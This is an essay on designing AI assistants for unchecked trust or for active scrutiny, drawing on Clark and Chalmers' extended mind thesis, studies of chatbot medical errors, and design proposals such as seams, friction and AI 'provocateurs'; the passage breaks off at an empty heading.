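# Should AI Assistants Be Designed for Seamless Trust or for Deliberate Scrutiny?

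## What it means to trust an assistant as one trusts one's own memory

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have to decide how much checking to expect of users. They can try to make an assistant so dependable and easy to use that people trust its answers as they trust their own memories, or they can design in steps that keep people evaluating what they read. The choice interests philosophers because some hold that a tool a person trusts without reflection can become part of that person's mind. It also interests experimenters, who can measure how often people accept wrong answers and what happens to skills that people stop practising.

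A man who takes verapamil for his blood pressure might catch Covid-19, be prescribed Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid, and ask an assistant whether he can take the two together. The drugs can interact, and the combination may lower his blood pressure too far, according to Fox Business' *Study finds ChatGPT provided inaccurate answers to medication questions*. When pharmacists asked ChatGPT that question in a 2023 study, it answered that there was no interaction, as MedCity News (2023) reported, and only about a quarter of its 39 answers were satisfactory. That model is obsolete, and its score doesn't show how accurate assistants are in late 2026. A Penn State team, using health questions an average internet user might ask, put the accuracy of AI answers at nearly 76% in 2026. Whatever the current rate, the assistant's design affects what the man does with the answer he gets.

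A developer who wants seamless trust would have the assistant reply in a line or two, and the man would act on the reply the way he acts on his memory that he is allergic to penicillin. All the developer's effort would go into getting the answer right beforehand. A developer who wants scrutiny might have the assistant first ask what he already believes about the two drugs, then show the relevant passage of the prescribing information beside its answer and make him confirm that he has read it. This would take him more time on every question, including the many on which the short answer was correct. In a design between these two, the assistant usually replies in a line or two, but when its sources conflict it stops and shows a warning that he can hardly miss.

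### Otto's notebook

The comparison with memory comes from an argument in the philosophy of mind that predates AI assistants and concerns the tools people use for their own thinking. Discussions of AI usually portray people and AI systems as separate parties whose goals need aligning, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe in *AI Extenders*, but much AI serves people as a tool of this kind.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They started with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit at all, so the on-screen rotation is part of how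 they solve the problem. Clark and Chalmers proposed that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

They then applied the idea to beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga clearly believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If so, part of what Otto believes lies outside his body. Philosophers call this the extended mind thesis, and they use the term "cognitive extension" for cases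 in which an outside resource counts as a literal part of someone's thinking. Clark was more convinced of the thesis than Chalmers, according to a footnote on the order of their names.

The most common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads the entry. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that one could equally say Inga believes only that her memory holds the address, and forms a belief about the museum when she consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because she simply uses her memory and ordinarily has no beliefs about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that the same is true of him.

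Plainly not every book or website is part of its reader's mind. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one, and these are the trust conditions:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. When he retrieves it, he automatically endorses it.
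4. He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers thought the first three conditions were crucial but the fourth, past conscious endorsement, was arguable, because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without consciously endorsing them. Clark's later restatement has only three conditions and omits past endorsement.

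In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Clark later ruled out Google on a mobile phone because people do not automatically endorse its results. AI assistants come closer to meeting the conditions. In August 2026 *Reclaim your extended mind*, in the newsletter for professionals metacircuits, applied the four conditions to the AI agents its writer works with every day and found that they met the first three but not the fourth. This is one person's account of their own habits, but it is easy to recognise.

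### What automatic endorsement lets in

The third condition is the one that matters for design. In Clark's restatement, retrieved information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", and the user should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. An example from Clark and Chalmers shows how such trust can mislead. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote in his notebook by mistake that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. On their account, he believes that the museum is on 51st Street and has no separate, correct belief in his head.

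If the man with the two prescriptions were in Twin Otto's place, using his assistant constantly and easily and accepting what it tells him without a second thought, he would believe a wrong answer about verapamil as soon as he got it. The habit that would qualify the assistant as part of his thinking would also lead him to accept its errors unchecked. *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (Naeem and Hauser, 2024) describes the worry that once AI extends a person's thinking, the AI's faults may become that person's own.

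If anything, the comparison with Otto is too favorable to the assistant. Otto checked every entry in his notebook once, when he wrote it down. That check is fallible, as Twin Otto's slip shows, but a user reading an assistant's answer for the first time has made no such check. A theory of belief may not need the fourth condition, but in practice it was Otto's only quality control.

A notebook entry reads the same however its owner comes to it, but an assistant's answer depends on the question. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes two users in an Oxford study who gave an AI system the same medical scenario in slightly different words. One mentioned the worst headache they had ever had and was told to go to an emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home, though the condition was life-threatening.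 Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, pointed out that doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. An assistant with accurate medical information can therefore still give dangerous advice, and a user who automatically endorses its answer has no reason to consider what they left out.

Someone who does stop to wonder fits the Otto 2-step. He believes that the assistant has given a certain answer, asks himself whether it is right, and then forms a belief about the drugs. For him the assistant is a source he consults, much like a stranger's opinion. A developer therefore cannot fully achieve both seamless trust and deliberate scrutiny for the same answer at the same moment. Clark's wording leaves some room, since he asks only that endorsement be "more-or-less" automatic and that scrutiny be unusual. People occasionally doubt their own memories too, and this doesn't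 stop the memories from being theirs.

### Two meanings of transparency

Writers on this question often say that a tool should, or should not, be "transparent", but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. One, phenomenal transparency, comes from philosophers' descriptions of skilled work and means that a tool disappears from its user's attention during skilled use. An experienced carpenter attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer, and a blind person who is used to a cane perceives the ground through it. This has been an ideal in computer design for decades. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, quote the design theorist Donald Norman's advice that a tool should feel like "a natural extension of the person".

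In AI policy, transparency usually means that people can inspect a system to find out what data went into it or why it produced a given output. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call this seeing into a technology and distinguish it from seeing through one, which happens when people use the technology without noticing it. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, points out that either can occur without the other. People may understand a broken device perfectly well and still be distracted by it at every step, while the inner workings of a device they use smoothly may be impossible to understand.

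Heersmink and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 in the second group. Users could not find out what text the models had learned from or why they gave a particular answer, yet users soon stopped noticing the interface and read the prose without effort. Heersmink and colleagues think this combination makes it hard for people to match their trust to what the system deserves. Publishing more about a model would make it easier to inspect, but a user absorbed in a conversation does not stop to read documentation. Andrada and colleagues see a tension between the two kinds of transparency, because seeing into a system requires some conscious attention to it, while seeing through it requires that attention to be elsewhere.

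People who don't notice a tool as they use it (phenomenal transparency) also tend to accept what it produces without checking (automatic endorsement), but either can occur without the other. Wheeler himself grants that a device people talk to is more likely to stay noticeable than one that projects information into their field of view. Yet the man with the prescriptions may be fully aware that he is typing into a chat window and still accept the answer without question, so making an assistant more conspicuous will not by itself make anyone evaluate what it produces. Philosophers also disagree on whether a tool must be phenomenally transparent to extend the mind. Wheeler's argument assumes that it must, while Naeem and Hauser cite several authors who deny it.

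### If the notebook is not part of Otto's mind

Many philosophers reject cognitive extension. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that ink on paper has meaning only through convention, while brain states get their meaning in some other way. They add that notebooks, photo albums and tattoos have too little in common with biological memory for one science to cover them all. Clark answers the first objection with the example of a person who pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic problem. The circles have their meaning by convention, but picturing them is surely thinking. He answers the second by saying that nobody can work out by reflection alone what regularities a science will find.

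The main alternative is embedded cognition, the view that outside resources support thinking, and are sometimes indispensable to it, without being part of it. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the disagreement is over whether some of what we ordinarily call the environment is literally part of a person's mind. Wheeler illustrates the difference with a phone full of numbers that its owner has never memorised. If the phone is part of her memory, losing it is like losing some of her neurons. If it only supports her memory, losing it may be disruptive and even distressing, but her mental machinery is intact.

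Developers still have to decide how readily people should accept an assistant's answers, because neither theory of the mind settles that. Suppose Twin Otto has no belief about the museum until he reads his notebook. He still reads "51st Street", accepts it and walks to the wrong place. Or suppose the assistant is only a source of information for the man with verapamil. He still either checks the answer or swallows the pills, and the pills affect his blood pressure whichever theory is true.

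The thesis does affect how much is at stake. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment might in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. On that view, a company that quietly changes the model behind an assistant comes closer to altering its users' memories than to revising a reference book. Wheeler argues that if a tool is part of a person's mind, the classifications it makes count among that person's own unconscious beliefs, and others may judge the person for them. Someone who thinks cognition is merely embedded can set both consequences aside and still worry about the pills.

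### Terms and positions

Friction is any design feature that makes a user pause, think or act before accepting an output, such as the confirmation step in the verapamil case. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside resource. Evan Risko, a University of Waterloo professor who studies it, told TIME (2026) that AI was starting to creep into "the things we thought were cognitively ours". Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. These do not always occur together. For example, a person who leaves arithmetic to an accurate calculator is offloading but not overrelying, and a person can overrely on an assistant for a task they could do well alone.

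There are three positions on how AI assistants should be designed. The first is that an assistant should be reliable and predictable enough for people to use its answers as they use their own memories, without checking them. The second, which Wheeler holds for some AI tools, is that an assistant should stay in the user's attention so that the user keeps judging its output. The third, which Naeem and Hauser hold, is that people should be able to rely on an assistant without thinking about it, provided they would notice if it stopped being reliable.

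## The case for assistants that users need not check

The idea that people should be able to use an assistant without checking it draws partly on interface design, where many have held that the best interface is one nobody notices. The computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote about "calm computing", technology that stays in the background of people's attention, and Wendt's *Designing for Transparency and the Myth of the Modern Interface* describes the "invisible interface" as its next frontier. The philosopher Alva Noë, whom Wheeler quotes, illustrates the ideal with a doorknob. People don't ask what the knob is when they come to a door, and "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design".

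Wendt thinks designers have taken this too far. People learn what a tool can do by handling it, and they constantly have to work around its flaws, which is hard if they can't find the tool. He prefers an interface like the glass of a phone screen, which people look and act through while knowing it is there. But he and the designers he criticises disagree only about how much of the user's attention a tool should take. Unlike a doorknob, an assistant gives answers that may be false, so anyone who wants people to accept them unchecked also needs an argument about belief.

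Carter, Clark and Palermos (2018), in *New humans?*, come closest to making this case. They ask how someone who thinks partly with technology can have knowledge, and they conclude that existing and future devices can allow for it. They write that tools that extend the mind should, in normal operation, "by-pass the epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, careful, conscious attention. They compare such a tool to a party guest who shouldn't have to keep showing an invitation and ID at the door.

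This describes what a tool must be like to become part of someone's mind, but a developer could accept this description and still decide not to build such a tool. The reasons for building one concern how people treat their own memories, the time and effort that checking takes, and people who cannot check.

### People do not audit their memories

The argument from memory has four steps:

1. People normally act on what they remember without first checking that their memory is reliable.
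2. They are entitled to do this, provided their memory is in fact reliable.
3. Whether something does the job of memory depends on how it works for the person, and not on whether it is inside the head.
4. So if an assistant is as reliable and as available as memory, its user is entitled to act on its answers without checking them.

Most of this case comes from *What "Extended Me" Knows* (Clark 2015), a reply to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Pritchard holds that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it results from the person's own cognitive ability. He thought Otto passed this test because he notices that his memory is failing and sensibly adopts a notebook to make up for it. Clark replied that he and Chalmers had deliberately left that part out of the story. People do not come across their own memory as an object and decide to use it, and the more carefully Otto inspects his notebook,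 the more it looks like outside equipment. On Pritchard's account, then, the notebook could not both be part of Otto's mind and let him know where the museum is. Clark avoided this conflict by dropping the requirement that Otto inspect anything.

Pritchard had already answered that people are born with their memory and senses, so nobody expects them to investigate these before relying on them, but someone who acquires a new device as an adult ought to form a view of how reliable it is. Clark doesn't share this intuition. He thinks designers could make a device that fits so well into people's routines that it gives them knowledge from the first moment. He borrows an example from Fred Adams, who pointed out that people with replacement lenses for cataracts trust what they see straight away without knowing why the lenses work.

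Clark also suggests that the lenses may be an exception because they are so easy to check. A patient who opens their eyes after the operation can tell immediately whether the room looks right, but the man who asked about verapamil and Paxlovid can't tell whether the answer is right just by reading it. Clark accepts that people will take some deliberate care when they first use most new tools. This matters for step 4, because the user has to find out somehow whether the assistant is as reliable as his memory. The argument is therefore compatible with a trial period, though not with making people check forever.

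### Checking uses up the attention a tool was meant to free

Parsell (2006) says that one reason to want the mind to spill into its surroundings is to reduce the load on it. Pen and paper do this for complicated mathematics. Parsell quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who traced human intelligence to the habit of off-loading as much thinking as possible into the environment.

People hand tasks to an assistant so they can attend to something else, and every check uses some of that attention. If checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, delegating the task has saved no work. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) cites research on generative AI that attributes lost productivity partly to people's shift from producing work to evaluating it.

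The strength of the argument from attention depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm an error would do. Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day, each check takes two minutes, and one answer in a hundred is wrong. Checking everything takes 40 minutes a day and turns up one error every five days, or one for every 200 minutes of checking. That is far too much time to spend catching errors about film release dates, but it may be worthwhile for errors about drugs. If nearly one answer in four is wrong, as the Penn State team found for health questions, finding each error takes only about eight minutes. The argument is therefore a good reason to leave most answers unchecked when an assistant is very accurate and little depends on the answer. It is a weak reason to skip checking the answer to the verapamil question, because the man usually knows when he is asking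 about something that could hurt him, and the check takes only two minutes.

Developers can also make checking faster. A link to the exact sentence in the prescribing information might cut the check to 20 seconds, and by the same reasoning, checking would then be worthwhile far more often.

### People who are in no position to check

Otto is not a typical user. He has Alzheimer's disease, so he can't check an entry against his own memory of the address. If he had to verify each address before setting out, he would have to find another person to do it.

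Naeem and Hauser imagine a similar user, Saira, who is blind and wears a device called EarSpeak that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer notices it talking. If asked, she would say simply that she is aware of a door. They contrast her with Amna, who had an early version that did not announce closed doors. Amna constantly had to work out whether silence meant a clear path. She found this so exhausting that it defeated the purpose of the device, and she decided to return it.

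EarSpeak is fictional, but Wheeler makes the same point with real equipment. In experiments that Paul Bach-y-Rita began decades ago, people blind from birth wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and an array of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh turned its images into patterns of touch. After a little practice they could judge the number, size and position of objects in front of them, and could reach out and pick them up. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could feel them again with effort, but then they lost their experience of the objects.

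This seems to me the most persuasive of the arguments for the people it concerns,

 but it carries over to AI assistants only in part. The people who learned to use the camera were those who controlled it themselves, by moving it or moving their bodies, and anyone who misjudged the position of a cup would find out on reaching for it. Someone who asks an assistant about two drugs gets no such correction. People who can't check are also the ones an error hurts most, as Twin Otto's walk to 51st Street shows. They have good reason to want a resource they need not question, and equally good reason to want it to tell them when it is failing.

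### Clark's hygiene and Oliveira's maintenance

The advocates do not recommend blind trust. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that combine brains with other resources, and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which the podcast episode *Extending minds with generative AI*, about the article, describes as a new skillset for reasoning with AI. According to New Scientist, he also worries that people who extend their minds into online services will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes those services unavailable.

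The philosopher wants people to use tools without consciously attending to them, but also to practise hygiene, and his 2015 paper suggests how the two fit together. In it he says that deliberate care works "temporarily against" a tool's being part of the mind, but he still values it, and he agrees with Pritchard that education should teach people to probe their sources as well as give them facts. On this reading, people are careful at intervals and use the tool unreflectively in between.

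In an interview for the Prindle Institute, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen said he trusts Google Search as he trusts his memory. He described trust as welding open a pipeline from the outside world into one's own thinking, and said the danger is doing this too eagerly and without care, as gullible people do. His view allows someone to choose their tools with great care and then not question each result.

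Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, thinks that care at the start is not enough. Unlike Otto's notebook, which stays as he left it, an AI system can change, and it can change its user. Oliveira cites research in which recommendation systems shifted people's musical preferences although nobody had designed them to. He adds a fourth condition, maintainability, to the three trust conditions in Clark's restatement. It requires people to keep evaluating whether the tool meets the other three for as long as they use it, and to stop using it if it doesn't. Developers would have to build in an off-switch before release.

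Maintainability is hard to combine with automatic endorsement. Oliveira writes that people must decide whether to keep the system in place "each moment the system is required to act", and a user who did that would be scrutinising every answer. Under a milder version, the user would accept individual answers but test the assistant occasionally, perhaps with questions he can already answer, and whenever the developer changes the model. These tests would reveal a general decline but would probably miss occasional wrong answers, possibly including the verapamil one, from an assistant that is usually right.

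Otto's case is a problem for either version. He has nothing to test his notebook against, and if he stopped using it, he would lose the information it stores for him. Someone else would have to evaluate it, but Oliveira leaves evaluation to the individual user. Oliveira also advises putting off joining human minds to AI systems until people understand them better, so he offers at most cautious support to those who want unchecked use.

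### Memory comes with warnings

The first step of the argument from memory omits the fact that memories differ in how certain they feel. People rarely check their memories deliberately, but someone who is sure of the first six digits of a phone number and doubtful about the last two will look the number up before dialling. People can reasonably trust their clear memories partly because the unclear ones feel unclear. If an assistant's wrong answers feel just like its right ones, a user who accepts them all is trusting it more than he trusts his memory.

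Clark's reply rests on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when it is wrong. The brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is in the circumstances and weights it accordingly. In fog, for example, it relies less on vision. All this happens without the person's awareness, and Clark argues that the same process can apply to a notebook as well as to a memory.

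Clark uses a story adapted from Pritchard to explain how someone can care about the truth without thinking about whether her source is reliable. A woman reads the temperature of her room from a broken thermometer, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading, so her beliefs come out true. The helper takes Wednesdays off. Over time her brain comes to associate signs that it is Wednesday with bad readings, and on those days she ignores the thermometer without ever realising that she distrusts it. Clark counts this as a real form of care about the truth.

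The story works because the errors come on a particular day, she sees the date every morning, and her brain gets enough feedback to connect the two. Naeem and Hauser point out that an AI system may fail rarely, subtly or apparently at random, and then its user may never find a pattern. Fluent writing makes this worse. Adhikari argues that people can mistake the fluency of an AI answer for truth, or even for their own understanding. If they do, fluency would make them trust a wrong answer more.

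An experiment with word lists suggests that the brain's automatic checks can fail completely. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them memorise it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident it had been there all along. A list is a much simpler tool than an assistant, and people also have confident false memories with no tool involved, but these volunteers failed to notice a change to a list they had made themselves only a short time earlier.

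Conscious checking can sometimes make up for this. Clark gives the example of a person who wonders whether they pressed the wrong key because their calculator shows a number far from their rough estimate. This check depends on having an estimate. The man with the two prescriptions asked because he had no idea of the answer, so "no interaction" would not surprise him.

### Building the missing warning

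An advocate can reply that if assistants lack anything like a feeling of uncertainty, designers should build one. Clark thinks tools can take over part of the brain's work of estimating reliability, and he ended his 2015 paper by describing a "delicate balancing act" for designers and users, who must be cautious about new tools while trying to absorb them fully into their thinking. One of his examples is an airport scanner that occasionally projects a false image of a suspicious object to keep a bored operator alert. Copying this directly would mean planting wrong answers among an assistant's right ones, which would be reckless with drug questions. A more promising example is his imagined phone that buzzes very gently near a certain kind of shop, until its owner seems just to know when to linger. An assistant might likewise give less reliable answers in a more hesitant voice or paler type,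 and users might come to trust those answers less without thinking about it.

Such a signal would help only if it accompanied the wrong answers, which depends on whether developers can calibrate it. Another question is whether the user needs to notice it. Orestis Palermos, Clark's co-author in 2018, argued in 2014 that people may trust their faculties and tools without reflection so long as they would become aware when something went wrong. Clark took this to mean conscious awareness and rejected even that requirement, because he thinks the brain's automatic adjustments are enough.

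They are probably not enough for a medical question. The woman with the thermometer ignores it on Wednesdays, but she doesn't look for another one because she doesn't know that anything is wrong. Similarly, a man who felt vaguely less inclined to believe his assistant might not realise that he needs to ring a pharmacist. He might take the Paxlovid anyway, or he might put it off, and delay has its own dangers if he has Covid-19.

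## The case for assistants that keep users checking

Wheeler argues that people should consciously notice some AI tools while using them, so that they can compare a tool's output with their own judgement rather than rely on a vague feeling of doubt to catch errors. He made this argument before ChatGPT existed, with wearable devices in mind. Other writers have since argued for scrutiny for reasons specific to chatbots.

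### Wheeler's argument against invisible tools

The argument starts from the claim that people stop noticing a tool they use skilfully, and that this can happen with an intelligent tool as well as with a hammer. Wheeler cites North Sense, a device attached to the chest with piercings that vibrates when the wearer faces magnetic north. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes it, reported that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations although the device was working. Wheeler then considers a "cognitive assistant", based on technology that James Kozloski of IBM patented, which would monitor its owner's activities, learn their patterns and supply whatever information the owner needed next.

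We can learn little from Babitz's report about a device like that, since anyone might get used to a vibration. Wheeler raises this objection himself in a later paper, *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, published in French in 2023. He replies that people's brains do a lot of sophisticated sorting and inference without their noticing, so sophistication alone doesn't make people notice a process. His argument requires only that some smart tools may become phenomenally transparent, and he claims no more than that.

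His second premise is that neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's assistants, sometimes classify things differently from people. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took a network trained to recognize pictures of cars and altered some of those pictures too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified the altered pictures, known as adversarial images, as not showing cars. Developers can train a network on such pictures, but Wheeler suspects that the problem would reappear elsewhere.

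Another argument is that people who don't notice a tool may not notice when its classifications differ from their own, and will act on them. Wheeler illustrates this with the iCart, a real supermarket trolley whose handle showed which of three health categories a product belonged to. He imagines a version that learned its categories from data and showed them as colours. A shopper who had stopped noticing the display would sometimes buy food that she would have judged unhealthy herself. The harm to her is limited to a few unhealthy purchases, but he expects worse from tools that influence how people classify one another.

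The last premise, that the tool's classifications count as the user's own beliefs, applies only if the trolley is part of the shopper's mind. Even then, others would presumably excuse her as readily as they excuse anyone for an unconscious belief that the person could not have detected. The rest of the argument does not depend on this premise, because she buys the wrong food either way.

Wheeler concludes that designers should perhaps avoid making such tools transparent. He assumes that only a transparent tool can extend the mind, so this is also advice against using this kind of AI to extend the mind. He does not object to transparency in "dumb" devices.

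### Rare images and everyday errors

Szegedy's team searched for alterations that would fool the network, and an ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain one by chance. Adversarial images therefore show that a network's categories can differ from people's, but not how often this happens in daily use. Someone could accept the second premise and still doubt that it matters to the shopper, unless a manufacturer designs packaging to fool her trolley. The example also makes checking look too easy, since anyone can see at a glance that an altered picture shows a car.

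The ordinary errors of chatbots are better evidence that AI mistakes will reach people, because they happen without an adversary. Heersmink and colleagues report that when one of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the Mona Lisa was painted, it answered 1802, while Google's search page gave the correct 1503. That model is long obsolete, but the Penn State results show that wrong answers about health were still common in 2026. Professionals miss such errors too. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) recounts that in April 2025 a law firm representing Anthropic used the company's own assistant, Claude, to format legal citations, and the errors Claude introduced came to light in court.

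But most of these are not the errors Wheeler describes. "1802" is a false date, and doesn't come from an unusual idea of what a date is. A closer match would be an assistant that decides which of 40 emails to include in a morning summary. Suppose it treats a hesitant message from a junior colleague as unimportant, when its user would have seen at once that the colleague was in trouble. The user never reads the message, so she can't disagree. This can happen without any tampering, and it would be harder to spot than a wrong date.

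Everyday errors support Wheeler's worry better than adversarial images do, but they weaken the case for his remedy. The lawyers presumably knew that they were using Claude. Looking closely at "1802" won't reveal the error to someone who doesn't know roughly when Leonardo lived. That person needs a second source, just as the user of the email summary needs the original emails, and making the assistant more noticeable provides neither.

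### Between transparency and intrusion

Wheeler doesn't want tools that interrupt all the time. The architect Usman Haque, who designs buildings that adapt to their occupants, would like people to hold "conversations" with them, comparing their own idea of a space with the machine's. Wheeler thinks this may go too far, because people don't usually want misunderstandings and arguments with their technology. He draws a comparison with the Muzak Corporation, which piped flattened versions of popular tunes into workplaces to keep employees' energy steady. People heard the tunes without listening to them. Wheeler would like smart tools to be more like music, which attracts attention even when nothing has gone wrong.

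In his later paper, Wheeler looks for this "sweet spot" in the philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of signs. A driver notices a sign for Edinburgh Castle and keeps driving, but she can question it if it points away from where she believes the castle is. Wheeler's working example is a device that Kalnikaitė and colleagues built in 2013 to clip onto a shopping trolley. When a shopper scanned a product, a row of lights showed how far the food had travelled, and their colour showed whether it was organic. A happy, neutral or unhappy face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb their shopping, though it slowed them down, and they scanned more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

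Wheeler takes the slowing down as evidence that shoppers could assess the device critically, but the result doesn't show this. The shoppers responded to an unhappy face by scanning other products with the same device, so they were scrutinising the groceries and trusting the lights. They would have done the same if the device had given the wrong mileage for every tin.

Wheeler calls his proposal "speculative and under-specified". Drivers soon stop reading the signs on their way to work, and he doesn't say how a tool can stay noticeable once people are used to it. He offers some guidance on which tasks call for interruption. Reicherts and Rogers (2020) gave people who were not data experts a conversational guide that prompted them about which chart to choose. They concluded that such guides suit unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while ordinary point-and-click interfaces suit people who know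 what they are looking for. Wheeler also concedes that it may be impossible to display a network's reasons for a classification, and he sets this difficulty aside. Without those reasons, a user who has no view of her own can't assess the classification.

### From seams to friction

Designers were looking for something similar 20 years earlier. Although Mark Weiser's idea of calm computing helped inspire the invisible interface, he favoured tools that stay apparent, with "beautiful seams" that people can use or adapt when they want to, according to MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues in *Seamful Ubiquity*. This is Matthew Chalmers, a computer scientist at Glasgow, not the David Chalmers who invented Otto. In the early 2000s, Chalmers and MacColl questioned in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* whether designers should always hide the joins between a system's parts. They argued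 that sensors are uncertain and representations ambiguous, and that people can use these imperfections if they can see them.

One example is a phone that shows the network's cells and their signal strength. A caller who sees a weak signal can ignore it or walk to the window. The display takes almost none of her time and shows her when the phone is likely to fail.

Some recent proposals value effort for its own sake. *The Effort-Reward Mismatch*, a 2026 journal editorial, argues that people have always built understanding by struggling with resistant materials and with other people, and that AI removes this struggle. It calls for "the deliberate preservation of inefficiency, impasse, and not-knowing". In an experiment it mentions, people given hard problems could ask for the answer before offering their own solution, but only 17% did. This suggests that many people enjoy working things out,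 at least when the problems are puzzles in a study and nothing depends on the result. The editorial also argues against removing difficulties because nobody can tell in advance which ones will prove productive, but that is just as much of a problem for a designer who has to decide where to add them.

A seam in an assistant might be a mark beside any sentence the system found no source for, and pure friction might be a forced ten-second wait. The man asking about verapamil and Paxlovid would benefit much more from the mark, because he can't work out whether the two drugs interact by thinking for ten seconds.

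### An assistant that argues back

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that assistants should prompt users to question their answers even when they have made no mistake. Sarkar describes a professor of American history who asked Bing's chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. It answered that by general consensus he was a complex and contradictory figure, who championed democracy and owned hundreds of slaves. This is hard to call an error, but a historian would still ask who had put this account together, from what sources, and what other accounts there are. A reader without that training might not. Sarkar suggests that the system could have added such questions to its answer, or shown the evidence for and against each claim in a diagram.

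Sarkar calls this role the "provocateur". A provocateur points out the weak arguments in someone's report and asks whether it is worth writing at all, whereas an assistant writes it for them. In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), he demonstrated a prototype with the fictional example of Clara, a drinks company employee who has to write a proposal about sustainable packaging. The software summarises her documents and turns her outline into paragraphs, but it also raises objections and alternatives as she reads and writes. She can dismiss them, and Sarkar thinks the process has worked if she understands her proposal well enough to be confident that an objection doesn't matter.

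This purpose differs from Wheeler's. Wheeler wants people to catch cases where a machine's judgement departs from theirs, and a perfectly reliable machine would give them few such cases to catch. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), which develops the provocateur idea, ranks the risk that people will stop thinking critically and defer to AI above the risk of factual errors. On that view, accuracy could make matters worse by giving people fewer reasons to think. Whether the ranking is right depends on how much ability people lose by deferring and how much that loss matters.

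Sarkar admits that constant criticism would frustrate users, and that designers don't yet know how many provocations to show, or when. In *It makes you think* (2025), he and his colleagues had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help, with and without provocations, mainly to learn how people experienced the provocations. Another problem is that an AI system also writes the provocations. Someone who accepts an assistant's answers automatically may accept its objections just as automatically, and a bad objection could lead Clara to abandon a sound argument.

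Provocation also suits the question about Jefferson better than the one about verapamil. The drug question has a correct answer, which the man can't reach by examining his assumptions. Sarkar would probably agree, since he considers techniques for making AI more accurate useful where an objective measure of quality exists, but he thinks questions that call for critical thinking rarely have one.

### Cues that stop working

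A man who does want to evaluate an answer about his pills may rely on the cues he uses with human speakers, but Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that chatbots make these cues useless. He draws on a theory by Dan Sperber and colleagues that people monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it, and accept it by default if they find none. People who talk fluently about a technical subject have usually had to learn it, and people who take trouble over someone else's problem usually care about that person. A language model easily produces fluent, friendly text about the user's exact problem, whether or not the content is true.

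Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it doesn't indicate knowledge as it would in a person. A good doctor will say when a question is outside her specialty, whereas a model may answer in the same assured style on subjects where its training data was sparse. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and also concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

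The evidence for Maynard's view is mixed. He cites experiments in which fluent statements seemed truer even to people who had knowledge that contradicted them, and others in which explicit warnings did not remove the effect. He also cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, in which AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. That study measured short-term changes of opinion on particular topics, which falls short of showing that people have lowered their defences. Maynard says that no one has yet tested his hypothesis directly.

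He also expects the effect to be weaker when people know that a decision is important, have expertise, compare several sources or have repeatedly seen the system fail. Knowing that the decision is important should protect many people who ask about prescriptions. People can also learn new defences, as they learned to discount advertising in the 20th century. Advertising was perhaps easier to learn about because advertisers obviously want to sell something, while users see no such motive behind a chatbot's answers. People also can't learn from a wrong answer if they never discover that it was wrong.

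If Maynard is right, an assistant that sounds hesitant when its answer is weak could restore one of the missing cues without interrupting the user. Clark's work suggests similar signals. The assistant could also state where its competence ends, as the good doctor does.

### When the false belief is the user's own

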